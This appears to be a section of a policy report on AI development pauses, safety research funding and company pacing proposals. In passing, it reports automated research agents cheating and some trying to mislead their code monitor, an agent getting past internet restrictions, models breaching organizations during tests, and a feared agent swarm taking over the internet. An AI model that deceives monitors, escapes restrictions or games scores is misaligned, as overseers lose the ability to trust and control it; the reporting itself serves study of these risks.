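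Commenters also named outcomes that his calculation omits. A superintelligence that obeyed a few cruel people could make life worse than death for everyone else, which would make an early launch less attractive. Medicine might also extend lives without superintelligence, and Bostrom agreed that this would lengthen the best delay. In his most pessimistic scenarios, where AGI already exists and research soon slows down, an initial risk of 80% justifies a pause of 6.3 years at present death rates. If death rates had already fallen to the level he expects from superintelligence, the best pause would be 9 to 18 years.

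### What the illustration leaves out

The three-number model counts only whether a catastrophe happens. It leaves out the effect of delaying cures, although using the ordinary death rate for h is a crude way to include it. It also leaves out the years people live before a catastrophe. As a result, giving up superintelligence for good can never be the best choice in the model, however dangerous superintelligence is, because a world without it would eventually suffer a catastrophe from the background risk.

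The calculation also assumes that a delay lasts as long as planned, but a deal like Plan A's might collapse. Suppose the chance of collapse is 5% each year, and that a collapse leads to an immediate launch at the original 30% risk. With h = 0.2% and τ = 5 years, the best planned delay falls from 17 years to about seven and a half. If a collapse left the safety gains intact, the case for shortening the plan would be much weaker.

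The most doubtful assumption is that safety research advances steadily just because time passes. If it did not advance at all, a 17-year delay would lower the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 70% to 68%. Research could stall because researchers lack access to advanced models, or because a ban on AI research covers the experiments they need. Bostrom adds that a pause could come too early, seem pointless and leave people less willing to pause when it would help. It could also push AI development into secret or military projects that take less care over alignment. In such cases a delay might increase the risk from AI.

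### What the calculations can settle

Under a formula like this, whether "a sane world would slow down" depends on p, τ and h. Some delay is worthwhile whenever p is greater than hτ/(1 + hτ). If τ is 5 years and h is 0.2%, that threshold is about 1%. People who oppose every delay have to say which number they dispute. They might think the initial risk is below 1%, that research during a delay would achieve almost nothing, or that each year of waiting costs far more than 0.2%. None of these numbers can be measured well, but evidence about one need not depend on the others.

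The best delay depends on which losses should count, and calculation cannot settle that question. Suppose two people accept the AI Impacts survey's median of 10% as p and agree that τ is 5 years. One wants to maximize humanity's chance of survival, uses a background risk of 0.2%, and gets a best delay of about 12 years. The other wants to maximize the life expectancy of people now alive, uses Bostrom's 2.5%, and concludes there should be no delay.

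## How large a safety research program should be, and how large it is

The best length of a delay depends heavily on how quickly safety research lowers the risk, which depends partly on how much research people do. Some authors have therefore set benchmarks for the research program.

### A third of the budget, or a moon landing

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in 2024) sets the most specific target, calling for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The target grows with the rest of the industry's research, so safety work should not fall further behind. But "ethical use" is a broad term, so a company could reach a third by working on bias and privacy without doing anything about loss of control.

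Others want a crash program like the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, called in 2023 for billion-dollar efforts as ambitious as the moon landing. Apollo and the Manhattan Project each cost roughly 0.4% of American GDP in their most expensive years, which would now be about $115 billion a year. They are a better guide to how much to spend than to how to do the research. Apollo's engineers could test a rocket, watch it fail and build another, but a failed test of superintelligence might leave no chance to try again.

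Neither target comes from weighing costs against benefits. Jones has tried to do that.

### Jones's calculation

American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. At that price, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, points out that if the danger is 10 to 20 years away, people might reasonably pay 5–10% of their income each year until then. That would be true only if the money removed the whole risk, so he adjusts for how much the spending achieves:

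s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of GDP to spend on safety, δ is the risk of extinction, and v is the value of a person's remaining life, about 180 times a year's consumption. η (eta) is the effectiveness of spending. If η is 0.01, spending 1% more lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current size. Jones considers 0.01 a cautious guess. With that value and a 1% risk of extinction, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%.

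Since v is measured in years of consumption, the result is best read as 1.8% of a single year's GDP. For the United States, that is about $520 billion, or $52 billion a year for a decade. This amount is proportional to η, so it falls to about $5 billion a year if spending is a tenth as effective, and to about $500 million a year if it is a hundredth as effective.

Jones also has a fuller model, in which each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. In his baseline, the 1% risk arrives in ten years and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. He counts only people now alive, except in the last row of the table.

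| Assumptions | Best spending (share of GDP each year) | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

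He then ran 10 million simulations with random inputs and a risk between 0 and 2%. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in a third of them, mainly those with low risk and ineffective research.

These percentages look much too high for such small risks. In the baseline, each person would pay about $134,000 over ten years. By Jones's own arithmetic, removing the entire risk is worth only $100,000, and this spending removes a third of it. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model measures income in ten-year periods but the value of life in years of consumption, so it overvalues lives by a factor of ten. With matching units, the baseline result is no spending, and 15.8% is the result for a 10% risk, the median in the AI Impacts survey.

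The corrected figure of zero is not very credible either, because the model's assumptions about small programs are pessimistic. Under them, the first $290 billion would remove only 0.7% of the removable risk, although a research field can probably do some of its most useful work with its first few billion dollars. Gilson (2026) quotes Jones as saying that he can't tell anyone exactly what the right number is.

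### What a program would have to achieve

It is easier to ask how much a program would have to lower the risk to be worth its cost. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. The table shows the required reduction for several ten-year programs, which is each program's cost divided by that figure.

| Yearly spending | Total over ten years | Fall in extinction risk needed to break even |
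|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $20 billion | 0.0006 percentage points |
| $115 billion (Apollo's peak share of GDP) | $1.15 trillion | 0.034 points |
| $290 billion (1% of GDP) | $2.9 trillion | 0.085 points |
| $4.6 trillion (Jones's baseline) | $46 trillion | 1.3 points |

If the risk is 1%, an Apollo-sized program would have to remove about a thirtieth of it to be worth its cost. If the risk is 0.1%, it would have to remove a third, which is a lot to expect. A program of $2 billion a year is worthwhile in either case unless safety research is nearly useless. The thresholds would be lower if the calculation included people in other countries or future generations.

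This supports Shulman and Thornley's more modest conclusion that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if they give future generations no special weight. Growiec and Prettner (2025) go further in *The Economics of p(doom)*, estimating that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid the risk, even if it is as low as LeCun thinks, about 1%. They call the present underinvestment "colossal". But their model assumes the payment buys complete safety, which no research program can guarantee, so their figure is a ceiling on what safety is worth rather than an estimate of a sensible research budget.

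### What funders spend

Philanthropists pay for much of the safety research done outside companies. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from the grantmaking platform Manifund, lists 13 funders as of November 1.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Its planned spending on catastrophic risks |
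| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | An estimate that includes biological and cyber defense |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | A target from a hiring page since taken down |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | The most it plans to give in all its focus areas |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100 million | Its target for the year |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Its recommended grants, mostly on extinction risk |
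| Seven others | $32 million | $138 million | Various estimates |

The columns add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals count some money twice, because some of these funders give to one another. They also include policy work, training and events, so the amount for technical research is smaller.

*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives narrower figures from the largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Recipients may take years to spend these commitments. One grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, for example, covers two years. The largest grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving.

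Government programs are much smaller. The British government's Alignment Project began in July 2025 with just over £15 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI and further contributions from philanthropists, and the government announced its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. In the United States, the current round of AI Forge, a joint program of the defense research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year of work on topics such as understanding and controlling AI systems, according to Manifund.

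Expected philanthropic spending for 2026 is about 1/28 of the $52 billion a year given by Jones's simple formula, and less than 1/60 of an Apollo program. It would meet the one-third target only if the world spent no more than $5.6 billion a year on AI research and development, and the frontier companies spend far more.

It is fairer to compare the safety and capability research that companies do themselves than to compare safety grants with investment in data centers, as people sometimes do. The data center comparison makes the gap look even larger, but data centers last for years and also serve customers, and safety researchers use some of the same chips.

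### Inside the companies

That comparison is difficult because much research serves both purposes. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. A company can therefore change its safety share by relabeling projects.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) assumes for its model that a frontier company uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. If these figures were accurate, safety would get about 9% of research compute, and the company would have to raise safety from 5% to 18% of its total compute to give it one-third of research compute.

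The extra compute would have to come from customers or from capability research. Gan compares the two by how much risk each removes for a given loss of service to customers. Taking compute from capability research delays both better models and the day when the company can switch its research chips to serving customers. A cut of a given size causes less delay if most compute already goes to research. At one frontier company, at least 73% of compute spending in 2026 went to things other than serving paying customers. At that level, taking compute from capability research means less loss of service for the same reduction in risk.

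In the model's main scenario, the company shifts compute from customers to safety, much of it early, and customers receive 11.5% less service than they otherwise would while AI advances to the level of top experts. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower. These large reductions depend on Gan's assumptions about how much safety knowledge a unit of compute produces, which nobody has measured for these systems.

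### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In 2023 OpenAI pledged to dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured so far to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. Outsiders could have compared that pledge with the amount it actually used. A new team called Superalignment, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever, would do the work.

OpenAI's 20% pledge was smaller than it sounded, because it applied only to the compute the company had at the time. If OpenAI's compute grew as fast as the world's, which doubles about every seven months, the promised amount would have been 6% of its total after one year and less than 0.2% after four. According to a source quoted by Quartz, the company also never specified whether it meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year.

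About half a dozen people familiar with the matter told Fortune (2024) that the team did not get it under either reading, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a brief summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1–2% of compute. The first account relies on unnamed sources and the second is secondhand, but both indicate that the company fell far short.

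In May 2024, less than a year after the pledge, Sutskever and Leike resigned. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups (Goldman, 2024). Leike said that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". About half of the company's safety-focused staff left in the few months up to August (Fortune, 2024). Some went on to do safety work elsewhere. Leike joined Anthropic, and Sutskever founded his own company.

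An industry target that avoided the faults of this pledge would have to specify a share of current compute, define what counts as safety research, and let someone outside the company check compliance. Gan notes that cloud providers can already tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. But they cannot easily tell whether the training is for safety research.

### Whether money is the constraint

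In 2023, Aschenbrenner counted about 300 alignment researchers in the world, compared with perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning. OpenAI's team for aligning systems too capable for people to supervise had about seven members. He thought most of the 300 were doing theory with little connection to real models, or improving techniques that would predictably fail on superhuman AI. He was still optimistic about alignment because, like Christiano, he thought the failure of such a small effort showed little about how hard the problem is.

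One rough count found about 600 full-time technical AI safety researchers in 2025, twice as many as in 2022, and about 500 people in governance and other non-technical work, up from 100. Funding has risen faster. If philanthropists paid all 1,100 people, the $1.85 billion they are expected to give in 2026 would come to about $1.7 million each. Headcount has probably risen since 2025, and much of the money pays for compute, but money for salaries is unlikely to be the main limit on the field as a whole.

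Coefficient Giving says that promising projects outnumber the people available to work on them, and that a shortage of its own staff is the main thing preventing it from doing more. A funder in that position could double its budget without doubling the amount of good research.

Applicants have a different experience. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports that the Alignment Project received more than 800 applications for its first 60 grants. This is weak evidence of a shortage of money, since many of the rejected proposals may have been poor. Manifund describes a smaller fund that offers better evidence. Its reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications, but its $1 million paid for only 33. At the average grant of about $30,000, less than $2 million more would have covered all the endorsed projects. Both accounts can be true if money is plentiful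 for established groups and scarce for newcomers, who need a reviewer's time before they can get a grant.

More fundamentally, researchers disagree about which work would help. Aschenbrenner doubted that mathematical theory or attempts to decode the inner workings of neural networks would succeed in time. He put most of his hope in experiments on current models and in using early AIs to help align later ones. MIRI thinks that approach will probably fail. Apollo's managers could divide a moon landing into thousands of engineering jobs, but researchers have no agreed list of the problems whose solution would make superintelligence safe. Coefficient Giving has responded by funding varied approaches, including $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Spreading money this way is sensible when nobody knows what will work, but much of it will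 probably go to approaches that fail.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

If AI systems could do alignment research, a shortage of human researchers would matter less. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether they could, at Anthropic in August 2026. The AI systems had to find training methods that would reduce each of ten known faults in a small open model. The faults included deception, flattery of the user, obedience to disguised harmful requests, and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants).

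For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a method and wrote a short paper explaining it before seeing any results. A separate AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test questions as training data or copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. Another program scored the result and posted it where all five agents could see and build on it.

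The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved, so raising a model from 60% to 80% scored one half. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of these scores over three to five tests, which meant that a method that left any one test unimproved scored zero overall. The researchers rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, and they kept one test hidden from the agents.

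On the hidden test, the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten faults. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years. They had up to eight hours to propose a method, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. For all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea did not help.

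Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best score came from about 150 attempts and may have been partly luck. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chips used for training, compared with $150 for a human researcher. At that rate, five agents working for 48 hours would cost less than $1,000.

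Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, train an early version of Opus 4.8 to correct all ten faults together. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version it produced scored 65% in a simulated audit of behavior. The released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Although the early version had already had some training relevant to alignment, the result is still encouraging for plans like Plan A, which need each generation of AI to help align a more capable one.

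The researchers caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight cases an agent tried to mislead the monitor about a forbidden plan. None of the reported methods came from cheating, but the researchers warn that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

All ten faults already had tests that the agents could use to check whether they were succeeding. Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, argue in a 2026 paper that automated researchers could be dangerous on problems where people have to judge the work themselves, because flawed judgment would let errors through. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such problems. They also did not check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks, which frontier models routinely undergo.

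Progress may also slow as the problems get harder. An agent can try hundreds of ideas when each takes half an hour, but some faults may appear only after a system has worked on its own for days. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Extra compute would allow more of these long experiments. But people would still have to design tests for faults they have not yet seen, and cheap automated researchers do not remove the shortage of people who can do that.

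## Calls to slow down, and the pauses companies have made

Safety research takes time as well as money, and the people who build frontier models increasingly say they need more time. Their requests to the industry provide another benchmark for an adequate response, and by the end of 2026 several companies had made pauses that can be compared with those requests.

### From the 2023 letter to conditional promises

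The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, organized the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and a government moratorium if companies did not act quickly. No leading company announced a pause.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks the six-month pause proposed in 2023 made little sense at the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anybody or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair objection to a pause for alignment research, but governments could have used the six months to prepare rules, however weak the models were.

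OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* had already rejected a permanent halt as neither possible nor desirable. But OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), published two months after the letter, suggested that developers might agree on a yearly limit on the growth of frontier capabilities, backed by an international inspection agency.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic made a promise that depended on test results instead of dates. It set out levels of risk and said it would not release a model until its safeguards matched the model's level. Other companies soon published similar policies. Anthropic's October 2024 update gave the example of a model that could significantly help someone build a biological weapon, according to Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*.

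The promise weakened as models improved. In 2023 Anthropic committed to define its fourth risk level, including the warning signs to test for, before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections but without the detailed tests for those warning signs, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated".

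In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was under control. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. That may be true, but Anthropic also had competitors when it made the promise. The new condition makes a pause least likely when the race is closest, which is when companies have the strongest reason to neglect safety.

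### The call for pacing

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development (quoted in CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). They did not ask for a slowdown itself, so they could sign and keep working at full speed. Their demand was much weaker than the 2023 letter's, though a slowdown would affect their own work.

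Amodei went further in September, giving two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI models. The first was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which alarmed him. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents that was more capable and just as badly aligned could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the whole internet.

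He thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, provided researchers used the time to improve alignment. Plan A and MIRI's treaty would each allow far more time.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would admit outside evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, which would need an antitrust waiver, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. This last step had four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

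OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that pacing was needed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

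### Amodei's five principles

In June Amodei had already called for binding rules under which unsafe models could not go on sale, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On November 30 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law based on five principles. Common Dreams (2026) and WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* give the main provisions:

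- **Risk assessment.** Companies would have to assess the dangers before training an advanced model or using it internally, not just before selling it.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or organizations they license would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Independent experts would work inside each company with access like an employee's.
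- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones.
- **Pacing.** Nobody could train or deploy a model above certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The speed limit is the most novel of these. Amodei compares it to the control rod that keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. Suppose each generation of AI takes c days to build its successor, and the successor must then wait w days before starting on the next. Then there can be 365/(c + w) generations a year. The table shows how this number would rise as AIs got faster at building their successors.

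| Time to build a successor | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 a year | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 20 days | 18.3 a year | 10.7 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 1 day | 365 a year | 24.3 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

A wait between model generations would have the desirable effect of barely slowing development when it is already slow and limiting it severely when it is fast. But fewer generations would not necessarily mean less progress, because each could be a larger improvement than the last, and companies could keep using older models for research during the wait.

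Amodei wants these rules to be a minimum that states can strengthen. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they comply, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

### Why he rejects a full stop

Amodei gives three reasons for continuing: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

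The first reason is a strong objection to a halt by democratic countries alone, but a much weaker one to a verified agreement that includes China, which MIRI and the AI Futures Project propose. Amodei's September plan includes a full pause as its highest level of coordination with China, so his claim that a pause is infeasible may be a judgment about present politics.

The New Indian Express questions Amodei's approach to China using a model of a two-player race from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one version, both players want to pause but fear the other will cheat. In another, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. Amodei assumes the second version and wants chip export controls to prevent the sprint. In the model, however, the laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of losing control of AI, not when it has fewer chips. This is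 a reason to share evidence of danger with China, though export controls could still gain time if China remained unconvinced.

The weight of Amodei's second reason, the benefits, depends heavily on his third, because waiting is worth less if the risk is already low. He thinks developers can make the risk very small by training models carefully, inspecting their inner workings and holding them back when something looks wrong. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. If MIRI is right that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, careful work with today's methods would not be enough. A promise to stop if Anthropic's own beliefs change is also hard for anyone else to enforce.

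### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be impossible to control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. Their proposal goes further than Amodei's case for pacing in one respect, because it would justify restraint even after researchers had solved alignment.

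Developers would also have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, which has become harder as models have improved. The proposal follows a November 22 essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who asked developers to agree on common measures of progress, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

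OpenAI would define the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th piece of a text that is N pieces long, its perplexity is:

exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ, and has published its progress on the measure despite the commercial sensitivity.

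Perplexity is a single number that changes gradually, so regulators could see a threshold approaching. But it depends on the test text and on how a model divides that text into pieces, so companies would have to standardize both. Perplexity can also miss abilities that a model gains from using tools or reasoning for longer, which is a good reason for OpenAI's plan to use other evaluations alongside it.

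The larger gap is that OpenAI proposes no value for the limit and says society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Altman called it a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI's limit could be well above Plan A's ceiling, so supporters of very different policies could all accept the principle.

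OpenAI also says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier company should make the same commitment. A company could keep this promise while building superintelligence as fast as it liked, as long as it thought people would stay in control.

### What the companies stopped

The table lists the main pauses of 2026. The OpenAI entries rely mostly on the company's own *Path to Astra* (2026), the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) and Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* describes Anthropic's latest measures.

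| Company and time | What stopped | How long | Trigger | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February–June | General release of Mythos | About 4 months | Its ability to find and exploit software flaws | Development of later models |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release; its largest planned training run of this kind | 2 weeks; until August 28 for the large run | The Hugging Face attack | The launch of GPT-6 Astra, from September 3 |
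| Anthropic, August | External cybersecurity tests; riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Its models' breaches of real organizations during tests | The launch of Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1 |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | Until it was confident in additional safeguards | An agent that got past internet restrictions on September 20 | Work on less capable models |
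| OpenAI, October | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | Failure to stay reliably within its authorized limits in tests | Sales of GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic, November | Initial training of its next frontier model | At least 6 weeks, to January | No incident; a precaution | The launch of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9 |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Until it detects misuse better | Concern about misuse | Sales of existing models |

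The Associated Press instead attributed OpenAI's September pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI's November post mentions the "real competitive cost" of the pause but not how long the pause lasted. Meta also delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

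These pauses address different dangers. Holding back a release keeps a model away from criminals, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and the company can still use the model internally to build its successor. Delaying training or internal use does more to prevent a loss of control. Anthropic has also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. It says it used the training delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues and to move staff to safety work.

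In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that much of the increase came from the help of AI. Anthropic's six-week delay was not a complete stop. But even if a company stopped completely for six weeks and then worked at double speed, 12 weeks after the stop began it would have made as much progress as it would have at the old pace without stopping, and it would be ahead from then on.

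### Measured by their own standards

Amodei asks Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has imposed only 14 days on itself. During that time, it will not use a new frontier model to make future models more capable, though safety work is exempt. He calls the rule an experiment and may lengthen it. A law would also hold back Anthropic's American rivals, so the shorter voluntary wait is not necessarily hypocritical. But the rule is a demonstration and not yet much of a safeguard, because if AIs ever built their successors in a day, it would allow about 24 generations a year, compared with four under a 90-day wait.

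OpenAI's standard is less precise. Pachocki said in September that development should move only as quickly as confidence in safety allows (Kumari, 2026, *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*). Altman told the United Nations Security Council that nobody should train an AI system without a strong case that it will remain under human control (The Tribune, *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*). Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra fits the spirit of both statements, since tests revealed the problem before the public release.

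The September pause fits Altman's standard less well. An agent had already escaped its restrictions during training, so any argument that it would stay under control had been wrong. Stopping afterwards was right, but the standard requires a sound argument beforehand.

OpenAI has also said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement until it is safe, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Amodei opposes full recursive self-improvement too. Both companies' standards leave open how much partial automation is acceptable.

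### Whether outsiders can tell

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that its training delay was real. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when its preparations are good enough. Anthropic did disclose a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on October 26, before selling shares to the public. Even Tech Trenches believes the company postponed something, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk. The disclosure is some evidence that the delay happened, but it does not show whether six weeks was enough.

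Embedded evaluators could answer some of these questions. Anthropic has given six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment team, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. They cannot see user data, legal material or the models' architecture. Evaluators must not own shares in Anthropic or take its funding. METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's permission, but Anthropic can have certain categories of confidential information removed. The White House accord of September encouraged other companies to take similar steps.

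The arrangement has already produced useful information. METR based its estimate that progress had doubled on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with staff. But Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals, says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment about much of that evidence.

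Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can report that Anthropic broke a commitment but cannot punish it. Publicity may still deter a company that recruits and sells on its reputation for safety, and the law Amodei proposes would give the government power to block a model.

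For the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2025, independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey of the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ overall, and Google DeepMind received a C. No company scored above a D on existential safety, which includes plans for controlling AI at least as capable as people. These grades came before the pauses of 2026. Companies also score higher for disclosing information, so a secretive company could be somewhat safer than its grade suggests.

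### Too weak, or too convenient

Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks Amodei's waiting periods are too short and that nothing in his proposal would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object that nobody knows how to reliably determine how dangerous a model could become. If so, case-by-case review might only give dangerous work official approval. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban superintelligence outright.

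Westover and Sheffield's objection is the most serious, because every threshold in Amodei's and OpenAI's proposals requires a test that people can trust. A fixed waiting period needs no such test, which is an argument for making it longer. MIRI's limits on computation also avoid the need for one.

Other critics see the proposals as self-serving. Brivael Le Pogam, cofounder of an AI video startup, argues that established companies would write rules that only they could afford to follow. He also says that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would regulate AI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that competition makes AI more dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. He doubts that the industry can restrain itself, and notes that Amodei did not delay selling shares to the public despite his concern.

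The charge that the rules favor incumbents is stronger for some rules than for others. Audits and embedded evaluators cost a small developer proportionally more. A waiting period could have the opposite effect. Anthropic's version covers only new models that advance the frontier. If Congress adopted that definition, the waiting period would hold back the leader while others caught up.

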